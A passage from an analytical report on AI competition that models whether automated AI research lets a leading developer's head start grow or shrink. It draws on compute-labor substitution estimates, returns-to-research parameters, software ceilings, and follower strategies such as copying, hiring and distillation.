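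When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in arithmetic operations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the company's largest model, and these require more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute as the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, meaning research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and labor must be used in fixed proportions. Both estimates use data from the same companies and years, so the opposite conclusions result from how compute is measured.

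The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected, because only changes affect the slope. If it varied, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption is a particular problem for the near-frontier version because it holds the number of experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond to having more or fewer.

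The one-third figure is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate also depends on how they calculated compute prices. Another method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. Their near-frontier estimate stayed around zero under both methods.

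Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a later paper with Cunningham and others that calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give research teams random amounts of labor and compute and measure the results. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What the estimates would mean for a lead

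If the estimate of 2.58 is right, AI labor would greatly speed up everyone's research, and the leader's advantage in the example would roughly double, from 4.6 to 10. A follower with few chips can currently stay closer by employing more people, because people substitute well for chips. It would lose that option as AI took over the labor.

If the near-frontier estimate is right, extra labor does not speed up any developer, and relative positions depend on the scale at which each developer has to test its ideas. Automation does not change how many experiments of a given size a developer has the compute to run. Suppose a leader and a follower each spend a tenth of their compute on their largest training run and the rest on experiments. A follower with 100 units trains a model with 10 and can run nine experiments of that size. A leader with 1,000 units trains a model with 100 and can also run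 nine full-size experiments, because each uses ten times as much compute. The two then improve their algorithms equally fast, and the leader's advantage comes from applying the improvements to a run ten times as large. But if the follower wants to test ideas at the leader's scale, one experiment uses all its compute.

### Other evidence on the weight of compute

Spending offers a rough check, because a company that spends its money well puts more into the inputs that contribute more. In simple models, an input's share of spending equals its weight in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two thirds and σ is 1, the leader's advantage with human labor is 10^(2/3), or about 4.6.

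OpenAI's staff reported that they valued their coding agents as much as 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. This trade-off implies a weight on compute of about 0.59 and a starting advantage of 3.9.

Interviews with AI researchers suggest an even higher weight on compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guessed that with 900 times the labor, AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The square-root formula would predict a factor of 30. The researchers' guesses imply a weight on compute between 0.56 and 0.90, and hence a starting advantage between 3.6 and 7.9.

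Each of these calculations assumes that σ is 1, and they rest on an old cost estimate, a hypothetical question and the opinions of five people from the interviewers' own networks. All of them imply that compute already counts for more than labor. If so, full automation would multiply the leader's advantage by between 1.3 and 2.8, less than the factor of 3.2 in the first example, because the leader already benefits more from its chips.

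Other arguments suggest that labor matters more than this. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares a future frontier AI company with a slow one that has a fifth of the staff, who are less able and work 50 times more slowly. Its guess is that the frontier company would match the slow one's total progress in at most a tenth of the time. If progress depended only on compute, the slow company's shortage of labor would not hold it back at all, which is hard to believe. But the thought experiment only covers having much less labor than a frontier company, and labor could be essential up to that company's level but add little beyond it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues that labor probably replaces compute more easily in AI research than economic estimates suggest, because those estimates could not draw on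 automated AI research.

### While people still do part of the work

The worked example switched directly from human labor to AI labor. During the transition, AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this stage using an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.61, taken from an existing economic model of AI automation, and gives a plausible range of 0 to 0.83. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output cannot exceed (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff would produce alone, however many chips the developer has. With half the tasks automated and σ at 0.61, the limit is about 5.9 times.

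The ceiling is the same for two developers with equal staffs, so it also limits what extra chips are worth. Suppose the follower's chips can supply ten times as much labor as its staff, and the leader's a hundred times as much. Tadepalli's formula then gives the following outputs, as multiples of what either staff could do alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
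|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 6.2 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

At 50% automation, ten times the chips give the leader only 1.3 times the output, because both developers are limited by the same number of people. Most of the leader's advantage appears at higher levels of automation. Going from 90% to 99% raises the leader's output by almost half but doesn't raise the follower's, because the follower's chips already supply all the labor they can. A small effect today would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of near-complete automation.

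Tadepalli deliberately leaves the computing power used for experiments out of the model, so the table shows only how chips matter as a source of labor. If experiments were also scarce, the leader's advantage would start well above 1 and rise less.

### Discoveries that are worth more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the most important discoveries of the past decade were far more useful to developers with large training runs. This report has so far assumed that a discovery is equally useful to everyone who has it.

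Gundlach and colleagues measured the value of a method by how much compute it saves. A method that reaches the same performance with one tenth of the compute has a gain of 10. An earlier study had estimated the total gain in training language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without a series of well-known improvements, and most gave a gain of less than 2. All the improvements together gave only 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

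Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared methods at several scales. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its gain over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolated to a 2023 training budget, the gain from switching to an early type of Transformer was a factor of about 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

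Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on competitors. The total gain was perhaps 20-fold for a small run of 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold for one of about 10^22, so it grew by a factor of about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in compute. If a leader has ten times the follower's compute and both adopt the Transformer, the gap in capability between them widens even though the ratio of compute stays the same. With the old methods, the leader would have needed about 23 times the follower's compute to produce a gap that large.

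The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformers had 29 million parameters. The 2023 budget is about a million times the compute at which the fitted data begin. Better tuning of LSTMs at large scale could shrink the difference. The study also stops in 2023 and didn't test improvements in data or reinforcement learning, which have since become much more important.

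An extreme formula in Cunningham and colleagues shows how strongly better algorithms could favor the developer with more compute. Capability equals training compute times algorithm quality, but a developer gains nothing from quality above its own compute level. Suppose the follower has 10 units of compute and the leader has 100. With algorithm quality at 10, the follower's capability is 100 and the leader's is 1,000. If AI researchers raise the quality to 100 and both developers get the improved algorithms, the follower stays at 100 and the leader reaches 10,000.

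The size of the models a developer can test on also affects whether it can make such discoveries. One researcher interviewed by Forethought said training with human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A developer that could test only on small models might have dropped the idea.

It is unknown whether AI agents will make more discoveries of this kind. On the NanoGPT speedrun, they have mostly found small improvements. The small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every scale they tried, and such improvements don't change the ratio between developers that share them.

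### Does scarcity make followers more efficient?

A developer with few chips has more reason to look for ways to use less compute. Epoch AI argues that companies short of compute try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a company with huge training runs tends to stay with proven methods because a failed run costs it more. DeepSeek developed influential methods, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. R1 also came after o1, so some of the saving may have come from knowing what to aim for.

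Cunningham and colleagues add that the bias toward large scale may partly reflect what researchers chose to look for. Compute was growing quickly, so they needed methods that work best in large runs, and they found them. Under a lasting shortage, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Such a method would narrow the gap even if the leader adopted it too, provided it helped small runs more than large ones.

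The main obstacle to offsetting a compute disadvantage with better algorithms is the size of the efficiency gain required. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need algorithms ten times as efficient. The compute needed for a given result is estimated to have halved every eight months, and at that pace a tenfold gain takes about 27 months. The follower would therefore have to be more than two years ahead of the leader in algorithms, and maintain that lead.

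The record doesn't suggest that scarcity produces such a lead. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This list covers only a few famous cases, and both companies also had many excellent researchers, so it doesn't prove that compute was the reason. But if scarcity gave a clear advantage, more of these advances should have come from labs with less compute.

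Companies with many chips also have good reasons to use them efficiently. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote much of the low-level code that runs on the company's chips, and that this and related work cut the cost of serving models by 20%. OpenAI was promoting the model, so the account is likely to be favorable, but the incentive is plausible because 20% of a large fleet is many chips. If a follower achieves the same 20% saving, the ratio between the two companies' effective computing power stays the same.

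### Could AI labor save experiments?

Cheap AI labor might also reduce the need for experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed suggested that AI could remove subtle bugs, stop failing runs early and draw more conclusions from each result. They expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often costs more than running it. Those gains would suit a follower, which can run small experiments but few large ones. The researchers disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. Some thought that good researchers already choose about as well as the noisy results allow.

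The limited evidence from actual use so far shows automated research involving more experiments rather than fewer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments to improve a small helper model that speeds up GPT-5.6 Sol's output, which raised efficiency by more than 15%. OpenAI doesn't report how much compute the experiments used, or how many experiments its staff would have needed for the same result. Compute per discovery could fall even as the number of experiments rises, but the company would still have a use for every chip it has.

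The NanoGPT speedrun results are more favorable to followers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' results leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If agents stop finding improvements that early, a leader that can pay for ten times as much agent work gains little from it, and a follower can afford to find most of the same improvements.

How soon automated researchers run out of ideas seems to depend on the model. On OpenAI's own NanoGPT test, GPT-5.5 scored 2.65% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.69%. Where model quality is the limit, a follower has more to gain from a better model than from more chips to run its current one.

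## When does a head start grow, and when does it shrink?

Suppose two developers have the same number of chips, AI does all their research, and one of them started earlier. The leader's better software lets each of its chips do more research. But the leader has used up more of the easy ideas, so each further improvement takes more work. Its head start grows if the first effect is stronger and shrinks if the second is. Estimates lean slightly toward growth, but they come from old data on human researchers, and most are too uncertain to rule out either answer.

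### A model of two developers

Let I be a developer's cumulative research effort, meaning all the research it has done so far. Its software efficiency S, the amount of useful work it gets from each chip, depends on that total:

S = I^r

The exponent r, called the returns parameter, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient.

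Since AI systems do the research, the amount of new research per month depends on the developer's compute C and on how much work each chip can do:

dI/dt = C × S = C × I^r

Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate of research effort, C × I^(r−1). The ratio between the leader's total and the follower's then grows at the difference between their two growth rates:

growth rate of (I_L / I_F) = C_L × I_L^(r−1) − C_F × I_F^(r−1)

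With equal compute, only the powers of I differ. If r is above 1, the leader's larger total gives it a higher growth rate, so the ratio grows. If r is 1, both powers equal 1 and the ratio stays the same. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the leader grows more slowly and the ratio shrinks. The ratio in software efficiency moves in the same direction.

For example, suppose the leader's software starts out twice as efficient as the follower's, and the follower needs eight months to double its own. Counting the follower's starting level as 1, the model gives these results after two years:

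| Returns parameter r | Leader's software | Follower's software | Ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 8 months |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 8 months |
| 1.4 | 85 | 15 | 5.6 | 8 months |

The lag is eight months in every row because the equation doesn't depend on the date. A developer with a given total of past research and a given amount of compute makes the same progress whether it reaches that point in January or September. The follower therefore repeats the leader's progress eight months later, and r affects only the size of the gap between them, which is the progress the leader made in the last eight months.

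The dividing line is at 1, where each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the pair needs two months, as long as the first doubling took. If it takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows down, while if it takes only three, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up.

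### Unequal compute

In this model, a developer with more compute moves along the same path faster. A follower with twice the leader's compute covers two months of the leader's path every month, while the leader covers one. It therefore closes an eight-month lag in eight months for every value of r in the table.

If r is above 1, a smaller compute advantage may not be enough for a follower to catch up. At an r of 1.4, a twofold software lead raises the leader's growth rate as much as 22% more compute would. A follower with 10% more compute than the leader would therefore fall further behind, while one with 30% more would catch up.

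More often the leader is the one with more compute. If r is below 1, its head start still fades, but the follower doesn't draw level. The ratio in software efficiency instead tends toward

(C_L / C_F)^(r/(1−r))

With an r of 0.5 and ten times the compute, this ratio is 10. Suppose the follower again needs eight months for its first doubling. A leader that starts 100 times ahead in software is about 33 times ahead after two years and 16 times ahead after ten. A leader that starts only 2 times ahead is 9.5 times ahead after ten years. In the long run, the software lead depends on the difference in compute and hardly at all on the size of the head start. The leader would also have ten times as many chips to run its software on, so it would eventually do about 100 times as much research as the follower.

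The lasting ratio is very sensitive to r. For the same tenfold difference in compute, it is 2.7 if r is 0.3 and 10,000 if r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, there is no lasting ratio, and the leader with more compute keeps pulling ahead for as long as the model holds.

The calendar lag no longer stays constant when the leader and follower have different amounts of compute. In the example where the leader starts out twice as far along, the follower takes ten years to reach a level the leader reached after 11 months, so the lag has grown to about nine years. The lag then keeps growing by almost 11 months a year, even though the software ratio has nearly stopped changing.

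The argument so far assumes that chips are needed only to run AI systems that do research. Many of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiments to need scarce compute too. If they do, better software speeds up research less, and the feedback is weaker.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for full automation by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of human research effort. If efficiency doubled twice while cumulative effort doubled once, r was 2. Forethought collected estimates of this kind that Epoch AI had made for several areas of computing:

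| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought gives image recognition the most weight of the five because it is closest to current AI. But the 90% range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

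*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives newer estimates for three subfields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a shrinking head start.

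Forethought raised the historical figures to a range of about 1 to 4 because they mostly leave out post-training, the software around a model, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, and the question is what would happen with a fixed supply. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that improvements in software alone would keep accelerating progress at about 50%. In the two-developer model, this means about even odds that one developer's head start over another with equal compute would grow.

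If r is above 1, the effect on a lead could be large. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate from the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates that, after full automation, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. At the initial pace, the leader's software is about 3.4 times as efficient as that of a follower eight months behind, a gap of a little under two doublings. If the follower were still eight months behind after those 17 months, the leader's software would be about 90 times as efficient, a gap of six and a half doublings.

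In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat r as uncertain and vary it together with the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the losses from having many researchers work in parallel, while holding compute constant. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, they think there is about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. An eight-month lag during such a year would equal at least two years of progress at the old pace in the first case, and well over six years in the second. The probabilities come from running the researchers' judgments about the inputs through a model, not from measurements.

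### How far to trust the estimates

The most serious problem is that compute and research effort grew at the same time. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger experiments, or from methods like the Transformer that help mainly in large training runs. Forethought adds that researchers may have made the easy discoveries at each new scale of compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have no new scale to explore, and the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than it did in the past. For both reasons, r at constant compute could be well below the historical figures.

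One detail in Chan and colleagues' calculation points the same way. The average estimate of how progress responds to the number of researchers is 1.40, which would mean that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number should less than double the speed of progress. The simplest explanation is that something else, probably compute, grew along with the number of researchers and contributed to the progress. The estimates are also noisy enough that the result could be due to chance.

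The measure of research effort is also rough. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. If the count misses a faster-growing neighboring field that contributed ideas, it understates the growth in effort, which makes the estimate of r too high. The opposite error is possible too.

Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the feedback in the simple model depends on how efficiently they can run one. Running a model more efficiently directly increases the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support. More efficient training produces a more capable model, and nobody knows how many additional researchers would match that gain in capability. Chan and colleagues note that even very many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would matter more than the estimates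 assume and r would be higher.

The formula itself is also uncertain. Forethought considers it more plausible than the alternatives, partly because many industries show a similar relationship between cumulative effort and cost, but lists it among the assumptions that could overturn the whole analysis if wrong. Economists have tested such formulas mostly where growth was a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here.

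These problems make me more confident that r is uncertain than that it is above 1. The compute problem biases all the estimates from AI in one direction, while the main reasons for a higher r depend on guesses about how much post-training and new abilities are worth.

The estimates also describe a future in which AI does all the research. For the present, when people still do much of it, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration would sustain itself, without more people or chips, if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents launched, the gain per point has been about 9%, though it appears to be rising. That estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people tend to overestimate, so the true gain may be lower. If the calculation is roughly right, feedback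 from AI isn't yet strong enough to make a head start grow by itself, though the leader can still pull away by other means, such as buying more chips.

### Training time and other delays

In the formula behind the earlier table, an r of 1.4 makes the leader's software infinitely good after about three years. This can't happen, partly because a better method doesn't help with research until there is a model that uses it. Forethought estimates that training a new top model takes about three months.

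Such a delay limits how far ahead a head start can put the leader. If each generation takes three months, an eight-month lead amounts to two or three generations, however fast the AI researchers think. If there is also a limit to how much each generation can improve on the last, the leader can be at most two or three such improvements ahead.

Developers could shorten the delay by relying on post-training, which takes much less time than a full training run, or by using more efficient training to make full runs shorter. In one of Forethought's examples, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the developer uses a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the delay slows acceleration without stopping it, and more generations fit into the same eight months.

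Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a model of the feedback. The central quantity is a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. A fraction χ of that gain survives testing, training and integration and reaches the next system. The last term, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1. A small head start over an otherwise identical rival behaves like such an improvement, so it grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1.

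The length of the cycle determines how quickly the head start can grow. However much research a developer does, a small advantage can't grow by more than a factor of R per cycle. If R is 1.5, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year with Burtsev's assumed delay of half a year, and about 5 with a delay of three months. A follower with the same R but a longer cycle would therefore lose ground even if it did as much research.

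In Burtsev's model, more chips or more staff make progress faster without changing R, so a leader's speed isn't enough to tell whether its lead will reinforce itself. A developer can be fast with an R below 1, and one whose R has just risen above 1 may at first look the same as one that has only bought more chips. No one has yet measured a, χ and σ, so Burtsev chose the model's values to illustrate different possibilities.

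### A ceiling on software gains

There must be some limit to how much AI a given number of chips can support. As developers approach it, r falls toward zero, and further research yields almost nothing. The leader reaches the limit first and slows down, which gives the follower time to catch up.

Forethought estimates that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more efficient before it reaches this limit. The first AI to match top human experts might need 10^29 operations of training, while a person's learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24, so matching human efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds seven more for improvements beyond the human brain, but that figure is little more than informed guesswork. In an online discussion of the paper on the speed of an intelligence explosion, one of its authors explained that the method was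 to interview people about possible gains and have others review the results, and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range.

The largest possible gap depends heavily on the height of the ceiling. Suppose that progress stops abruptly at the ceiling in the table's case with an r of 1.4 and an eight-month lag. If the ceiling is a trillion times the follower's starting level, the follower has improved only about 400-fold when the leader reaches it, so the leader's software is briefly some 2.5 billion times as efficient. If the ceiling is 1,000 times that level, the leader is never more than about 18 times ahead.

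In both cases the follower reaches the ceiling eight months after the leader, and the software ratio returns to 1, so the only remaining difference is in chips. The figure of 2.5 billion shouldn't be taken literally, because it ignores training time, but for any r above 1 with equal compute, the gap widens, reaches a maximum and then closes. The head start would have lasting effects only if the leader used the interval to gain something the follower couldn't later match.

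The ceiling may also rise. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough can make room for further improvement after progress has slowed. If one developer makes the breakthrough and keeps it secret, it gets a new head start even if the others had caught up. If a follower makes it, the order can change.

### Disagreement among experts

Toner and colleagues report that participants at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Among those with strong views, one group expected rapid progress toward nearly full automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still worse than people at some important tasks. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven improvements build on each other and capabilities grow extremely fast, is possible and worth preparing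 for.

The disagreement reflected four different pictures of how automation works. In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over more and more of the research, and the gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold. In the "fizzle" picture, AI also takes over the work, but the results are too small to drive further improvement. These correspond roughly to an r above 1 and an r below 1, so an explosion favors a developer with an early start and a fizzle favors one with more chips.

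In the other two pictures, research still needs people. One applies Amdahl's law, the principle that unautomated tasks limit how much the whole process can speed up. If people still have to devise new research programs, for example, a head start in AI is worth less, as in the earlier figures for partly automated research. In the "expanding pie" picture, each advance creates new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress could be very fast, but a developer would need capable people to stay ahead, so a follower that could hire them might keep up.

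Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away evidence against it. For example, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard when the workshop took place. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. Similarly, a growing share of automated tasks could mean that full automation is near, or only that AI is finishing the tasks that were always easy to automate.

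Better measurements, including the research spending figures discussed earlier, could still narrow the disagreement about r. But Tadepalli points out that there is no agreed way to measure research automation, and that it is unclear which data would measure the feedback. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments, because more historical data would have the same problems as the data researchers already use.

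### Does the lag stay constant?

Arguments that faster research will widen a lead often assume that the follower stays a fixed number of months behind. If so, the gap in capability must grow as the leader speeds up. In the two-developer model, the lag stays constant because both developers have the same fixed compute and the same r, and neither learns from the other.

Small changes to these assumptions change the lag. For instance, the lag shrinks if both developers get more chips on the same day, as in the earlier example in which both doubled their pace at once. AI could also shorten the lag by making it easier to work out how a rival's model was built or to steal its code.

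Models that look more realistic can contain the same assumption. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes the capability gap and the calendar lag from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. The follower starts six months behind, but Gan takes this number from a judgment in an AI Futures Project scenario, so it is not evidence about the current or future lag. The lag can then change because the follower does its own research and absorbs part of the leader's.

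Exchange between developers matters even more in Burtsev's model, where one developer's improvements can raise another's productivity. In a scenario with three closed labs, the leading lab starts with an R of exactly 1, little knowledge passes between the labs, and their capabilities slowly diverge. In an open scenario, all three developers have an R below 1, so none could sustain acceleration alone, but they share improvements so freely that the group accelerates. The open group takes 2.8 years to get from the first of two capability thresholds to the second, compared with 6.1 years for the closed labs. The values are again illustrative, but they show that a developer's lead can depend as much on what its rivals learn from it as on its own r.

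There is little evidence so far that trailing developers stay a fixed time behind the leaders. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were fewer months behind in mid-2026 than in 2025, while research at the frontier was speeding up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a study of 12 developers, also found that those behind tended to catch up. For each extra point a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next models improved by about half a point more in that category. The effect was strongest for weaker models.

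Part of that pattern may be a statistical artifact. A developer that scores badly partly through bad luck tends to do better next time even if nothing has changed. The study also compares categories of skill, so a developer could catch up in its weakest category and still fall behind overall if the leader was improving faster. And it covers released models, which rivals can test and learn from.

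## How much can followers copy?

A follower can copy a leader's ideas, hire its researchers, train on its model's outputs or steal the model itself. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that companies with about a tenth of the frontier developers' compute could use copying to shrink the gap severalfold but probably couldn't close it. The analysis left out stolen models. A tenfold difference in compute is realistic, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

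Copying methods can remove only the part of a lead that comes from better methods. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and methods that are three times as efficient, so its effective compute is 30 times as large. A follower that copies every method brings the ratio down to 10. To get below 10, it has to invent something the leader lacks or obtain what the leader's compute has already produced, for example by distilling or stealing the leader's model.

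### Ideas

A follower can sometimes rebuild an advance from very little information. One of Epoch AI's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not the exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind did not publish until the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team used roughly half as much compute as DeepMind.

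Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several developers released their own, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, one of the fastest copiers was a leading company with plenty of chips. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make Anthropic's lag longer than two weeks.

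In both cases, the most useful information may have been that the method worked. A developer that knows a result is possible can put far more people and chips into reaching it, and it skips some dead ends. But it still has to run experiments to find the details. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They wouldn't need to if they could simply copy finished methods. The follower then has to do the training run itself, which Epoch AI assumes takes three months, and the leader keeps improving during that time.

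Economists have measured such spillovers in other industries. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. An effect of that size doesn't suggest that spillovers could replace nine tenths of a developer's compute, although market value isn't the same as AI capability.

Ideas also travel from followers to leaders. Large American developers read the academic literature and can study Chinese open-weight models and the papers that come with them. The follower probably still gains more, since it has more to learn. But if both sides adopt a method that helps them equally, the ratio between them stays the same. A method that works best in large training runs helps the leader more.

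### People

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. The new employer can gain this knowledge in the time it takes to hire someone, which could save it months of experiments. Nobody appears to have measured the average time saved.

Leaders can hire more easily than followers. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000. Adjusted for local prices, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people do move from leaders to followers, for instance from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, and a follower can learn more from such a hire than a leader would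 from hiring someone at a weaker company. Overall, though, staff moves probably don't favor followers.

Employees can also take documents with them. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking confidential AI files and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such files could hold far more detail than a person remembers, but the recipient would still need the chips to use them.

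### Distillation

Distillation in the original, strict sense means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Rivals can't do this with a closed model because they see only the text it produces. Instead, they collect prompts, have the teacher answer them, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the remaining answers.

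Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found examples of distillation, in which Chinese teams used the output of US models to train their own (published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation may come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

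DeepSeek published one of the clearest tests of the method in early 2025. It trained several small Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, or around 4 billion tokens. All of these models are now far behind the frontier, but the results show how much survived in students of different sizes:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (varied mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
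|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token, and R1 has many more parameters in total. The largest student kept about nine tenths of R1's score on AIME, and the smallest kept little more than a third. On the easier MATH problems, even the smallest student kept 86% of R1's score. A follower that distills into a small model can therefore look close to the leader on one test and be far behind on a harder one. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

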